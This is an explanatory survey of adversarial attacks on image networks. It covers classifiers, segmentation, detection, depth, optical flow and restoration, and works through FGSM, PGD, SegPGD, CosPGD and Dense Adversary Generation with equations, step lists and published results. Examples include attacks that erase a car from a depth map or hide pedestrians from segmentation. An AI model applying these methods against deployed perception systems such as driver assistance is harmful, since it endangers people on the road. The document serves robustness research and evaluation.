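# Adversarial examples across image models, from classifiers to depth and regression networks

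## What counts as an adversarial example when the output is not a class?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's output becomes wrong while the correct output stays essentially the same. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, neural networks that assign one label to a picture. Researchers have since found adversarial examples for networks that label every pixel, estimate distances, follow motion, output a single number or restore damaged images.

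Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made hard-to-see changes to a set of unrelated photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". The average change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, made a similarly invisible change to a street photograph taken from a moving car. Their network outputs a distance for every pixel, and after the change the vehicle ahead disappeared from its depth map.

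The ostrich case is easy to describe because the label changed. A depth map consists of numbers instead of a label, and these shift slightly whenever the image changes at all. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of a shift makes the map wrong, and they have not agreed on one way to do so.

### Networks, losses and tasks

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The next layer takes the result as its input. In an image network, the first layer takes the pixel values and the last layer produces the answer. The layers that turn the image into features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects, form the backbone, which several tasks can share.

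A loss is a single number that measures how far an output is from the correct one, such as the squared difference between predicted and true distance. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, which give the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the output worse. Most attacks start from that calculation.

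| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | one image | one label from a fixed list |
| Semantic segmentation | one image | a label for every pixel, such as road, car or sky |
| Object detection | one image | a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score |
| Monocular depth estimation | one image | a distance for every pixel |
| Stereo matching | two images from side-by-side cameras | the sideways shift of every pixel between them, which gives its distance |
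| Optical flow | two successive video frames | the horizontal and vertical motion of every pixel |
| Image restoration | a noisy, blurred or otherwise damaged image | a repaired image |

Segmentation, depth, stereo, optical flow and restoration are dense prediction tasks, meaning that the network outputs a value for every pixel. Segmentation assigns each pixel a class label, so its errors are wrong labels. The other four are regression tasks, in which the network outputs real numbers instead of class labels. Regression also includes networks that output one number, such as a steering angle or a person's age. A detector outputs both class labels and box coordinates, so its errors can be wrong labels or shifted boxes.

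The tasks differ less than their outputs do. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), current depth networks start from large pre-trained image models such as DINOv2 or Stable Diffusion and are then trained further on images with known depth.

### The size of a change and the kind of attacker

The perturbation is the change the attacker adds to the input image. A norm measures its size as one number. The max norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use.

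An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A max-norm budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses this budget against a depth network. Wong and colleagues removed the car with a budget of 0.02, or about five steps.

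The max norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel white in a colour image gives a max norm of 1, the highest possible, but a Euclidean norm of only about 1.7. Changing every value in a 640 by 192 colour image by 8/255 gives a max norm of about 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 19. Because the Euclidean norm grows with image size, *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) rescales it so that a budget of 0.01 always means an average change of 1% of the colour range.

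A small perturbation norm is a proxy for the condition that the correct output stays the same, and other proxies are possible. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) added artificial fog to road scenes. The fog changes the pixels a great deal, but they reasoned that a person would still steer the same way. They call this condition "task-perceptual similarity".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either learn from the model's outputs or compute the perturbation on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target model.

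An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to produce a particular one, such as the label "ostrich". Schmalfuss and colleagues note that targeted attacks on a classifier can replace untargeted ones, because an attacker can target every possible label in turn and keep the most successful attack. An attacker can't do the same with a depth network because there are too many possible depth maps to try.

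Most perturbations are designed for a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many images, though its effect on each is usually weaker. An adversarial patch is a visible, unrestricted pattern confined to a small region, which an attacker can print and place in a real scene. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) describes patches that cause large motion errors far from the patch itself. Instead of printing a patch, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected light patterns onto real objects until parts of them disappeared from the predicted depth.

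### Classifiers have a boundary

Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in December 2013 and introduced the term. Attacks on simpler models are older. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) cites 2005 work on spam detection by Lowd and Meek, and Szegedy and colleagues also found that linear classifiers were vulnerable. Their deep-network result was new and strange because the perturbations were so small. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

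A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. An attack succeeds if it moves the image across one. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: the changed image lies within a fixed distance of the original, both belong to the same true class, and the classifier labels the original correctly and the changed image incorrectly.

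Even for classifiers, researchers disagree on the definition. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, wrote that the field had no standard definition. He preferred one that requires only that an attacker intends the input to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. These compare the model's output on the changed input with its output on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the changed input. The three definitions agree if the model classified the original correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. Diochnos and colleagues favour the true label of the changed input, since only that comparison guarantees a real mistake. However, labels for changed inputs are usually unavailable, according to *Statistically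 Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019).

### Regression does not

Diochnos and colleagues remark that their definitions extend to any loss function. This is formally true, but requiring one output to "differ from" another rules out very little when the outputs are real numbers. A depth network's output on a changed image almost always differs from its output on the original, if only in the fourth decimal place. It also differs from the true depths even without an attack, because no network gets every distance exactly right.

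In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) wrote, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) still found no formal definition of an attack for regression. One of its experiments used a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. A perturbation of one brightness step per pixel raised the network's typical error from about 8.7 years to 10.8. That increase is measurable, but the task doesn't define how large an error must be before an estimate counts as wrong.

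The simplest repair is to choose that point by hand. Machiraju and Balasubramanian count an attack on a steering network as a success if the angle moves by at least a chosen amount θ:

‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖ ≥ θ

where N is the network, x the image and φ(x) the changed image. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) applies a similar rule to networks that read brain signals. For a steering angle this is reasonable, since an engineer can work out what deviation takes a car out of its lane. But the rule measures movement away from the network's own earlier output. If the correct angle is 10 degrees, the network outputs 4, and the perturbation moves it to 10, then a threshold of 6 degrees records a successful attack on a network that is now right. Measuring error from the correct angle avoids this, but then a poor network can exceed the threshold with no attack at all.

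Error thresholds work less well on dense outputs, because averaging over pixels hides large errors in small regions. Suppose a car 10 metres away fills 2% of a depth map, and a perturbation moves those pixels to 40 metres and leaves the rest unchanged. The error is 300% on the car but only 6% on average. A perturbation that increases every depth by 10% has an average error of 10%. With a threshold of 8% average error, the second perturbation would count as adversarial and the first would not.

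Wong and colleagues avoid the threshold by choosing an incorrect target depth map in advance, for instance the original with the car removed, and measuring how close the network's output comes to it. This works very well for making a car vanish, but it is a poor measure of damage in general because the score depends on the choice of target. If the target is the original scene stretched by 5%, the unperturbed output is already within 5% of it, so an attacker can score well without changing anything. If the target is an upside-down street, an attack that gets halfway there scores badly, even though the resulting depth map is useless. For optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore measure attack strength and network robustness separately, using the attacked output's distance to the target for the first and its distance to the unattacked output for the second.

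Nguyen and Raff start from a different observation: in regression the output *should* usually change when the input does. Their data sets are mostly tables, such as house prices with facts about the neighbourhood, and a slightly different neighbourhood has a slightly different price. So they would object only to a change in output that exceeds the change in the true answer:

|f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |f\*(x) − f\*(x + Δ)|

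Here f is the network, f\* the true function and Δ the perturbation. This is probably the most principled of the three criteria, but it can't be applied directly because f\* is unknown. Nguyen and Raff estimate the allowed change from how much the correct answer differs between each training example and its nearest neighbour. When they test their networks, however, they assume that the perturbation does not change the true answer, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

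For images, whether the criterion works depends largely on what the correct output describes. It works for an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reproduces it, because the correct output is the input itself and changes by exactly the perturbation. The distance to a car, however, is a fact about the street, and editing a photograph does not change it. The allowed change is therefore zero, so every shift in the output, however tiny, counts as adversarial under the criterion. Optical flow can fit either case, depending on how it is defined. Schmalfuss and colleagues define it as apparent motion between frames, so altered frames have a new correct answer, which is generally unknown. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, define it as the real motion of surfaces projected into the image, which pixel noise cannot affect.

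This criterion can also never catch a network that outputs the same depth map for every image. Such a network is useless, but its output never changes too much. Oei and colleagues use the example of a constant output to argue for reporting stability and accuracy separately. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the classification counterpart in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that altered the true class, according to human labellers, while classifiers with provable robustness kept their original predictions.

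Most work on regression gives up the yes-or-no question. It fixes the budget, searches for the worst output within it, and reports the size of the error. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, give this a precise form. They take the largest gap between the model's output on any permitted input x′ and the true value at the original x, raise it to a power q, and average over inputs:

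E [ max |f(x′) − f\*(x)|^q ]

Their theory gives a threshold above which the attack starts to matter. For a true function of bounded slope, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee is of the order r + n^(−1/(d+2)), where r is the budget, n the number of training examples and d the number of input values. The attack starts to matter once r exceeds the second term, the error due to limited data. This threshold is near r = 0.1 for three inputs and 100,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. For a 640 by 192 colour image, which has 368,640 input values, it is near r = 1, the entire brightness range, so the result gives no usable threshold for images.

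### Error measures

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. For segmentation, the usual measure is mean intersection over union. The score for each class is the number of pixels that have the label in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that have it in either, and the mean is the average of these scores over the classes. If the true and the predicted car each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score for that class is 50/150, or 0.33.

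Absolute relative error, a common measure for depth, divides the size of each error by the true distance and averages the results over all pixels. A prediction of 12 metres for an object at 10 metres has a relative error of 0.2. Root mean squared error squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. It has the same unit as the output and gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres have a plain average of 3 metres but a root mean squared error of about 4.6 metres.

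The measure for optical flow is end-point error, the straight-line distance in pixels between the tips of the predicted and true motion arrows, averaged over the image. An arrow that is off by 3 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically has an end-point error of 5 pixels. For patch attacks, *Detection Defenses* (2023) excludes the pixels under the patch, so the score covers only damage elsewhere in the image.

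These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the network's output is being compared with. Wong and colleagues compute absolute relative error against the attacker's target, so a low value means that the attack worked, whereas a low error against the true depth would mean that it failed.

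## How is the worst small change to an image computed?

An attacker who wants the largest possible error within a perturbation budget has to solve a search problem. Write η for the perturbation, f for the network, y for the correct output and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation that achieves

max L(f(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

No practical method finds exactly the small change that maximizes the loss of a large network, so attackers approximate it, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

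### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest approximation, the fast gradient sign method. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of gᵢηᵢ over all pixel values, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to value i. The max norm lets every ηᵢ range from −ε to ε independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when each ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

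η = ε · sign(∇L)

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the loss has derivatives 0.5, −2 and 0.1 with respect to them, and each value can change by at most 0.1. The method changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.26. The third value changes as much as the second, although its derivative is twenty times smaller, because the limit applies to each value separately. The Euclidean norm instead limits the combined size of the changes, so the best step, ε∇L/‖∇L‖, changes each value in proportion to its derivative. This step is a special case of a formula that Balda and colleagues derive for a family of norms.

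The method needs only one gradient calculation. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues expected a single step to work because they consider networks nearly linear. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the worst perturbation. But if the loss curves, its slope at the original image can be a poor guide to its value at the edge of the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method to be fast, not to find the best perturbation.

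### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues improved the results in 2016 by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from random starting points. It is now the standard attack, known as projected gradient descent (PGD), and works as follows:

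1. Pick a random starting image whose values all lie within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the brightness range back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
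6. If there is time, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

In symbols, each iteration is

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))]

where Π is the correction in step 4, called a projection. The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. In a targeted attack, L measures the distance to the attacker's target and the step goes the other way.

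With a common setting of ε = 8/255 and α = 0.01, each step changes a value by about 2.5 brightness levels. A red value that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches about 122.6, 125.1 and 127.7, and the projection then caps it at 128.

A procedure like this can stop at a local maximum, a perturbation that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and simple photographs. For each of several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts. The perturbations lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher losses could exist. They tested only classifiers that assign one label to each image.

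### The Jacobian and the regression case

For a regression network, Balda and colleagues replace the network near the image x with its linear approximation:

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + J·η

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. It has one row for each output and one column for each input value, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. With this approximation the squared error splits into three terms:

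‖f(x) + Jη − y‖² = ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)ᵀJη + ‖Jη‖²

The attacker often doesn't know y, for instance the true distance of every pixel. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the clean prediction f(x) is close to y and use it instead. The first two terms then vanish, and the attacker only has to maximise the length of J·η, which is the distance the output moves.

This problem has an exact solution under the Euclidean norm. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The worst perturbation has length ε and points along the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. It moves the output by ε times the square root of that eigenvalue.

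Take a network with two inputs and two outputs, a budget of 0.1 and the Jacobian

J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]]

JᵀJ is then [[25, 20], [20, 25]]. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 raises both inputs by about 0.07 and moves the output by 0.1 × √45, or about 0.67. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) moves it by about 0.22.

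The max norm allows each input to change by the full 0.1, so the permitted perturbations fill a square. The length of J·η is convex, meaning it curves upwards, so its maximum lies at a corner. The corner (1, 1), where both inputs rise by 0.1, changes the outputs by 0.3 and 0.9, a distance of 0.95. The corner (1, −1) changes them by 0.3 and −0.1, a distance of 0.32. The other two corners are the negatives of these and give the same distances.

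Four corners are easy to check, but n inputs give 2ⁿ corners. Twenty inputs give more than a million, and a photograph usually has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more. The general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in n unless P equals NP. Balda and colleagues relate it to MaxCut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Here the two groups are the inputs that increase and the inputs that decrease.

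A fast approximation takes the columns of J from longest to shortest and gives each one the sign that best agrees with the sum so far. In the example, the two columns, (3, 4) and (0, 5), point in similar directions, so the method gives them the same sign and finds the worst corner. It is not guaranteed to find the worst corner in general.

### Why the gradient can be zero

Storing J is often impossible. For a network that reproduces a 680 by 480 colour image, J has nearly a trillion entries. The gradient of the squared error avoids the problem, because a computer can calculate it without ever writing out J:

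∇L = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y)

But this formula fails if the attacker substitutes f(x), the prediction on the clean image, for y. The squared distance from that prediction has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero, and an attack that starts there and follows the gradient never changes the image.

Balda and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the gradient at a random nearby point. The gradient at a perturbation η is approximately 2JᵀJη, which is generally not zero. In the example, starting at (0.02, −0.01) gives a gradient of (0.6, 0.3). Both components are positive, so gradient-sign steps lead to the worst corner, (0.1, 0.1).

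A start at (0.05, −0.05) gives (0.5, −0.5) and leads to the corner (0.1, −0.1), where the output moves only a third as far. This corner is a local maximum, so further steps don't help. In this example, about one in ten uniformly random starts ends at this corner or the opposite one, (−0.1, 0.1), which moves the output by the same amount. A few restarts almost always find a better corner.

Using the true outputs to measure error avoids the zero gradient, but the attack can still end at a local maximum. Suppose the two outputs are already off by 0.2 and −0.1. The gradient-sign method chooses the change (0.1, −0.1), which increases the total error from 0.22 to 0.54. Another corner of the allowed range, (−0.1, −0.1), would have increased it to 1.00. A single gradient-sign step finds the worst change for a linear classifier with two classes, but it can miss almost half the possible error for a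 linear network with two numerical outputs.

### Many pixels at once

For dense prediction, the usual loss is the sum or average of the losses at all pixels. Someone attacking a segmentation network wants to change as many labels as possible, but raising this loss doesn't always produce more wrong labels.

The standard loss for labels is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's score has size 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the size is 0.99. A pixel that is already misclassified can therefore contribute about ten times as much to the gradient as one that is still classified correctly, though the attacker gains nothing by lowering the correct label's probability further. Croce, Singh and Hein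 (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, prove bounds showing that this imbalance holds for any number of classes.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, therefore split the loss into two parts, one for pixels with the correct label and one for pixels with a wrong label:

L = (1 − λ) · L(correct pixels) + λ · L(wrong pixels)

The rest of the procedure is ordinary PGD. Setting λ = 0 ignores wrong pixels altogether, as an earlier attack called Dense Adversary Generation does, but those pixels can then return to the correct label. Gu and colleagues therefore raise λ during the attack, setting it to (t − 1)/(2T) at iteration t of T. In a run of 20 iterations, λ is 0 at the first iteration, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last. The attack first concentrates on pixels that are still correct and later treats all pixels almost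 equally.

This rule needs classes because it sorts every pixel into correct or wrong. A predicted distance is almost never exactly right, so nearly every pixel of a depth map would count as wrong from the start, and the two-part loss would have almost no correct pixels to separate from the wrong ones.

### Cosine weights

*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the two groups with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's output at that pixel and the correct output. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

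In segmentation, the output at a pixel is a list of class probabilities, and the correct output is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The pixel's weight is the cosine similarity between the two lists. If the first of three classes is the true one, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a weight of 0.997, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.12. The weight falls gradually as the prediction gets worse. In a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the similarity to the target, so pixels far from the target get the most weight.

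For regression, Agnihotri and colleagues first apply softmax, the function that turns class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, to both the output and the correct answer. This lets the formula work on any list of numbers, but it discards information because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. For example, a motion of (5, 5) pixels and no motion both become (0.5, 0.5). In a targeted attack towards zero motion, a pixel with a motion of (5, 5) would therefore get a weight of zero, although it is about 7 pixels from the target. A depth map has only one value per pixel, which softmax always turns into 1, so the formula as written gives every pixel the same weight.

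Agnihotri and colleagues compared the attacks under a max-norm budget of 8/255. They used DeepLabV3 to segment everyday photographs, RAFT to estimate optical flow, and NAFNet and Restormer to sharpen blurred images. The target of the flow attacks was zero motion everywhere. The measure for deblurring is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which drops by 10 decibels when the average squared error grows tenfold. In every row of the table, a lower number means a stronger attack.

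| Test | Iterations | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DeepLabV3: mean intersection over union (%) | 3 | 10.69 | 6.76 | 4.44 |
| Segmentation, DeepLabV3: mean intersection over union (%) | 40 | 6.79 | 2.69 | 0.08 |
| Flow, RAFT, street scenes: end-point error to target (pixels) | 40 | 7.3 | 7.53 | 4.8 |
| Flow, RAFT, animated film: end-point error to target (pixels) | 40 | 2.8 | 2.66 | 1.6 |
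| Deblurring, NAFNet: signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | 5 | 10.27 | – | 8.67 |
| Deblurring, NAFNet: signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | 20 | 5.95 | – | 5.81 |
| Deblurring, Restormer: signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | 5 | 11.41 | – | 11.36 |

In segmentation, plain PGD gained little from more steps. The attacked network scored 6.79% after 40 iterations and 7.01% after 100, while CosPGD brought the same network's score close to zero. This doesn't contradict the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues, which was about how high the loss gets, because a higher loss in segmentation doesn't always mean more wrong labels.

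CosPGD's advantage is less consistent for regression. Agnihotri and colleagues found that it performed about as well as PGD in untargeted attacks on optical flow and in attacks on denoising. They explain that an attacker can raise the average flow error equally well by changing a few pixels drastically or many pixels slightly. Unlike a wrong label, an error in pixels or metres can keep growing, so an attack that concentrates on the worst pixels still raises the average error. CosPGD also did no better than the targeted flow attack by Schmalfuss and colleagues, which doesn't weight pixels.

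For deblurring, the cosine weights probably differ too little to matter much. If colour values lie between 0 and 1, the similarity after softmax never falls below about 0.67, even between opposite colours such as pure red and cyan. NAFNet is the exception, but most of the gain there had disappeared by 20 iterations.

Even for segmentation, researchers disagree about how the attacks rank. Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a budget of 12/255 and 300 iterations. CosPGD left it with a mean intersection over union of 26.4%, against 15.8% for SegPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that the result depends heavily on how CosPGD converts scores to weights. CosPGD left 21.1% with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately, and 12.7% with softmax, while SegPGD left 11.3%. With softmax, CosPGD was ahead at 20 iterations, so its main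 benefit on this network seems to be speed.

### Why weak attacks make networks look robust

Robustness to a given budget depends on the worst permitted perturbation, which may be worse than any that an attack finds. A network that does well under attack may therefore be robust, or the attack may have been poor. In an extreme case, an attack that starts at the clean image and uses the clean prediction as the truth has a zero gradient, so it finds no error in any regression network.

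A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used, as tests of the same trained segmentation network, a PSPNet, show. Xu and colleagues trained it with DDC-AT, their own form of adversarial training, and released it as a robust model. Its mean intersection over union on clean photographs is about 76%. With a budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues reduced this to 28.5% with 10 iterations of PGD and to 10.5% with 100. Croce and colleagues measured 1.3% with 300 iterations of SegPGD, and 0.0% when they ran several attacks with different losses and kept the most damaging result.

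Combining attacks helps because they have different weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image and found that none was the strongest on all networks. They had doubted earlier claims of robustness because the supposedly robust networks performed almost as well on clean images as ordinary ones, whereas robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy.

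A weak attack can also give the wrong ranking of networks by robustness. After 5 iterations of PGD, Agnihotri and colleagues measured 10.27 decibels for NAFNet and 10.15 for a simpler deblurring network, which suggests that NAFNet is slightly more robust. After 20 iterations, NAFNet was clearly less robust, with a score of 5.95 against 7.85. CosPGD gave this same ranking after only 5 iterations, with 8.67 for NAFNet and 10.15 for the simpler network.

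## Are segmentation and detection networks vulnerable?

Small perturbations can make a segmentation network mislabel nearly every pixel and make a detector miss or mislabel most objects. Researchers showed both in 2017, on networks that newer designs have since replaced. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found the same weakness in newer segmentation networks, but the evidence on recent detectors is less complete.

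### Many classifications in one image

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) observes that both tasks consist of many classifications on the same image, and calls each item to be classified a target. In segmentation, every pixel is a target. In detection, the targets are proposals, candidate boxes that the network generates and then classifies one by one. An attack on these networks has to change the labels of many targets at once, rather than the single label an image classifier produces.

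Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, works as follows:

1. Pair every class with a randomly chosen wrong class, for example "dog" with "train".
2. Find the active targets, which are those that the network still classifies correctly.
3. For each active target, compute the gradient that raises the score of the wrong class and lowers the score of the correct one. Add up these gradients.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is half a brightness step, and add it to the image.
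5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no active targets remain, or for at most 200 iterations in segmentation and 150 in detection.

If f_c(x, t) is the score of class c for target t, l the correct class and l′ the wrong one, each change to the image points along

Σ [∇f_l′(x, t) − ∇f_l(x, t)], summed over the active targets

Suppose a pixel on a dog has a score of 8 for "dog" and 3 for "train". The attack lowers the "dog" score and raises the "train" score. Once any wrong class has the highest score, the attack removes the pixel from the sum.

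Detection adds a difficulty because the network generates new proposals for the perturbed image, and it may classify these correctly even if the attack fooled all the original ones. Xie and colleagues therefore made the network keep more overlapping proposals, raising the average from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Almost any box the network might propose later is then within a few pixels of one the attack already covered.

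The usual score for detectors is mean average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object enough, commonly with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Average precision averages this share as the confidence cut-off falls and the network finds more of the objects, and mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all classes. The table gives mean intersection over union for the segmentation network FCN and mean average precision for the detector Faster R-CNN, both in percent, on everyday photographs.

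| Network and backbone | Clean images | Perturbed images | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 48.0 | 4.0 | 48.0 |
| FCN, VGG | 65.5 | 4.1 | 65.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 58.7 | 3.6 | 58.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |

For the last column, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The shuffled perturbations hardly changed the scores, so the errors came from the pattern of the original perturbations, not their size.

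The segmentation scores may understate the damage. The attack left background pixels alone, and background is one of the 21 classes. A perfect score on background and zero on every other class would average 4.8%, so the networks probably got almost nothing else right.

Dense Adversary Generation has no fixed perturbation budget, which makes these results hard to compare with later ones. Xie and colleagues measured the perturbations afterwards. For FCN with the VGG backbone, the typical change to a pixel, combined over its three colour values, was about 0.003 of the brightness range, or three-quarters of one brightness step. They concluded that detectors are harder to attack because they have more targets, but their iteration counts don't clearly support this. The attack needed an average of 32 and 54 iterations for two segmentation networks, and 47 and 41 for two detectors.

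### One perturbation for half a million labels

An attacker can adjust about 150,000 values to change the single label a classifier assigns to a 224 by 224 colour image. A segmentation network outputs 524,288 labels for a 1024 by 512 image, which leaves the attacker only three values per label. Each label also depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. The receptive fields of different pixels overlap, so a change that produces the desired label at one pixel can undo it at another.

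Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, found it surprising that universal perturbations exist for segmentation. They attacked FCN-8s on street scenes, running a targeted gradient-sign attack for 60 iterations with the gradient averaged over many training images. To reduce conflict between pixels, they set the loss to zero at pixels where the network already gave the desired label a probability above 75%.

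In one experiment, Metzen and colleagues tried to make the network output the segmentation of a single, arbitrarily chosen street, whatever the input image showed. In another, they tried to make it output its own segmentation without the pedestrians, with each pedestrian pixel relabelled to match the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. Pedestrians fill only a small part of most images, so an attack that weighted all pixels equally hid just 41% of pedestrian pixels. The researchers therefore gave those pixels almost all the weight. The table shows results on images not used to compute the perturbations.

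| Budget (brightness steps) | Pixels matching the chosen street | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

With a budget of 10, the network output nearly the same street for every image. The 60.9% at the smallest budget overstates the attack's effect, because street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so many pixels would match that street without an attack. Removing pedestrians also changed the labels of about one in seven of the other pixels, and Metzen and colleagues thought that a person who looked closely at the result would become suspicious.

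The perturbation for the chosen street looked like a faint version of that street, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, it produced a segmentation that strongly resembled the target.

### Observations from classification that did not hold

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight segmentation architectures on everyday photographs and street scenes. They used attack budgets from 0.25 to 32 brightness steps and reported how much of its clean score each network kept under attack. Several of their results contradicted earlier findings on classifiers.

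Mądry and colleagues had found that classifiers with few weights were the most vulnerable. Among the segmentation networks, however, E-Net, which takes up 1.5 megabytes, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which is 341 times larger. Unlike Dilated-Net, E-Net has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and networks with these connections were generally more robust. The studies of classifiers had varied only the width of the layers, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

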